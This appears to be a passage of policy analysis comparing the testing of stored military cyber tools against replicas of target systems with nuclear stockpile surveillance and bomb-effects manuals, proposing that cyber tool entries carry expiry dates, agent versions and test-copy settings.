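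Regular tests of stored cyber tools are the counterpart of nuclear surveillance. Whenever the manufacturer of the depot's controller releases new software, testers can install it on the copy and run the tool again. They learn whether the tool would still work after the update, but they may not know whether the depot has installed it.

Other practices depend on a target that stays the same. Analysts can combine data from thousands of strikes because the same bombs hit similar walls. Missile engineers can estimate results between a few tests because physical quantities usually change smoothly, and collateral damage estimation works because blast fades with distance. A margin like the one for warheads makes sense for some physical effects of a cyberattack, such as how long a pump can stand idle before its seals fail, but there is no accepted way to calculate one for a network that somebody else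 can reconfigure.

A bomb's entry in the manuals can stay useful for decades, but an entry for a cyber tool would need an expiry date, after which planners should stop using the figure unless someone has checked the target again. The entry would also need to give the version of the agent, the settings of the copy of the target used in the test, and the date of the intelligence used to build that copy.
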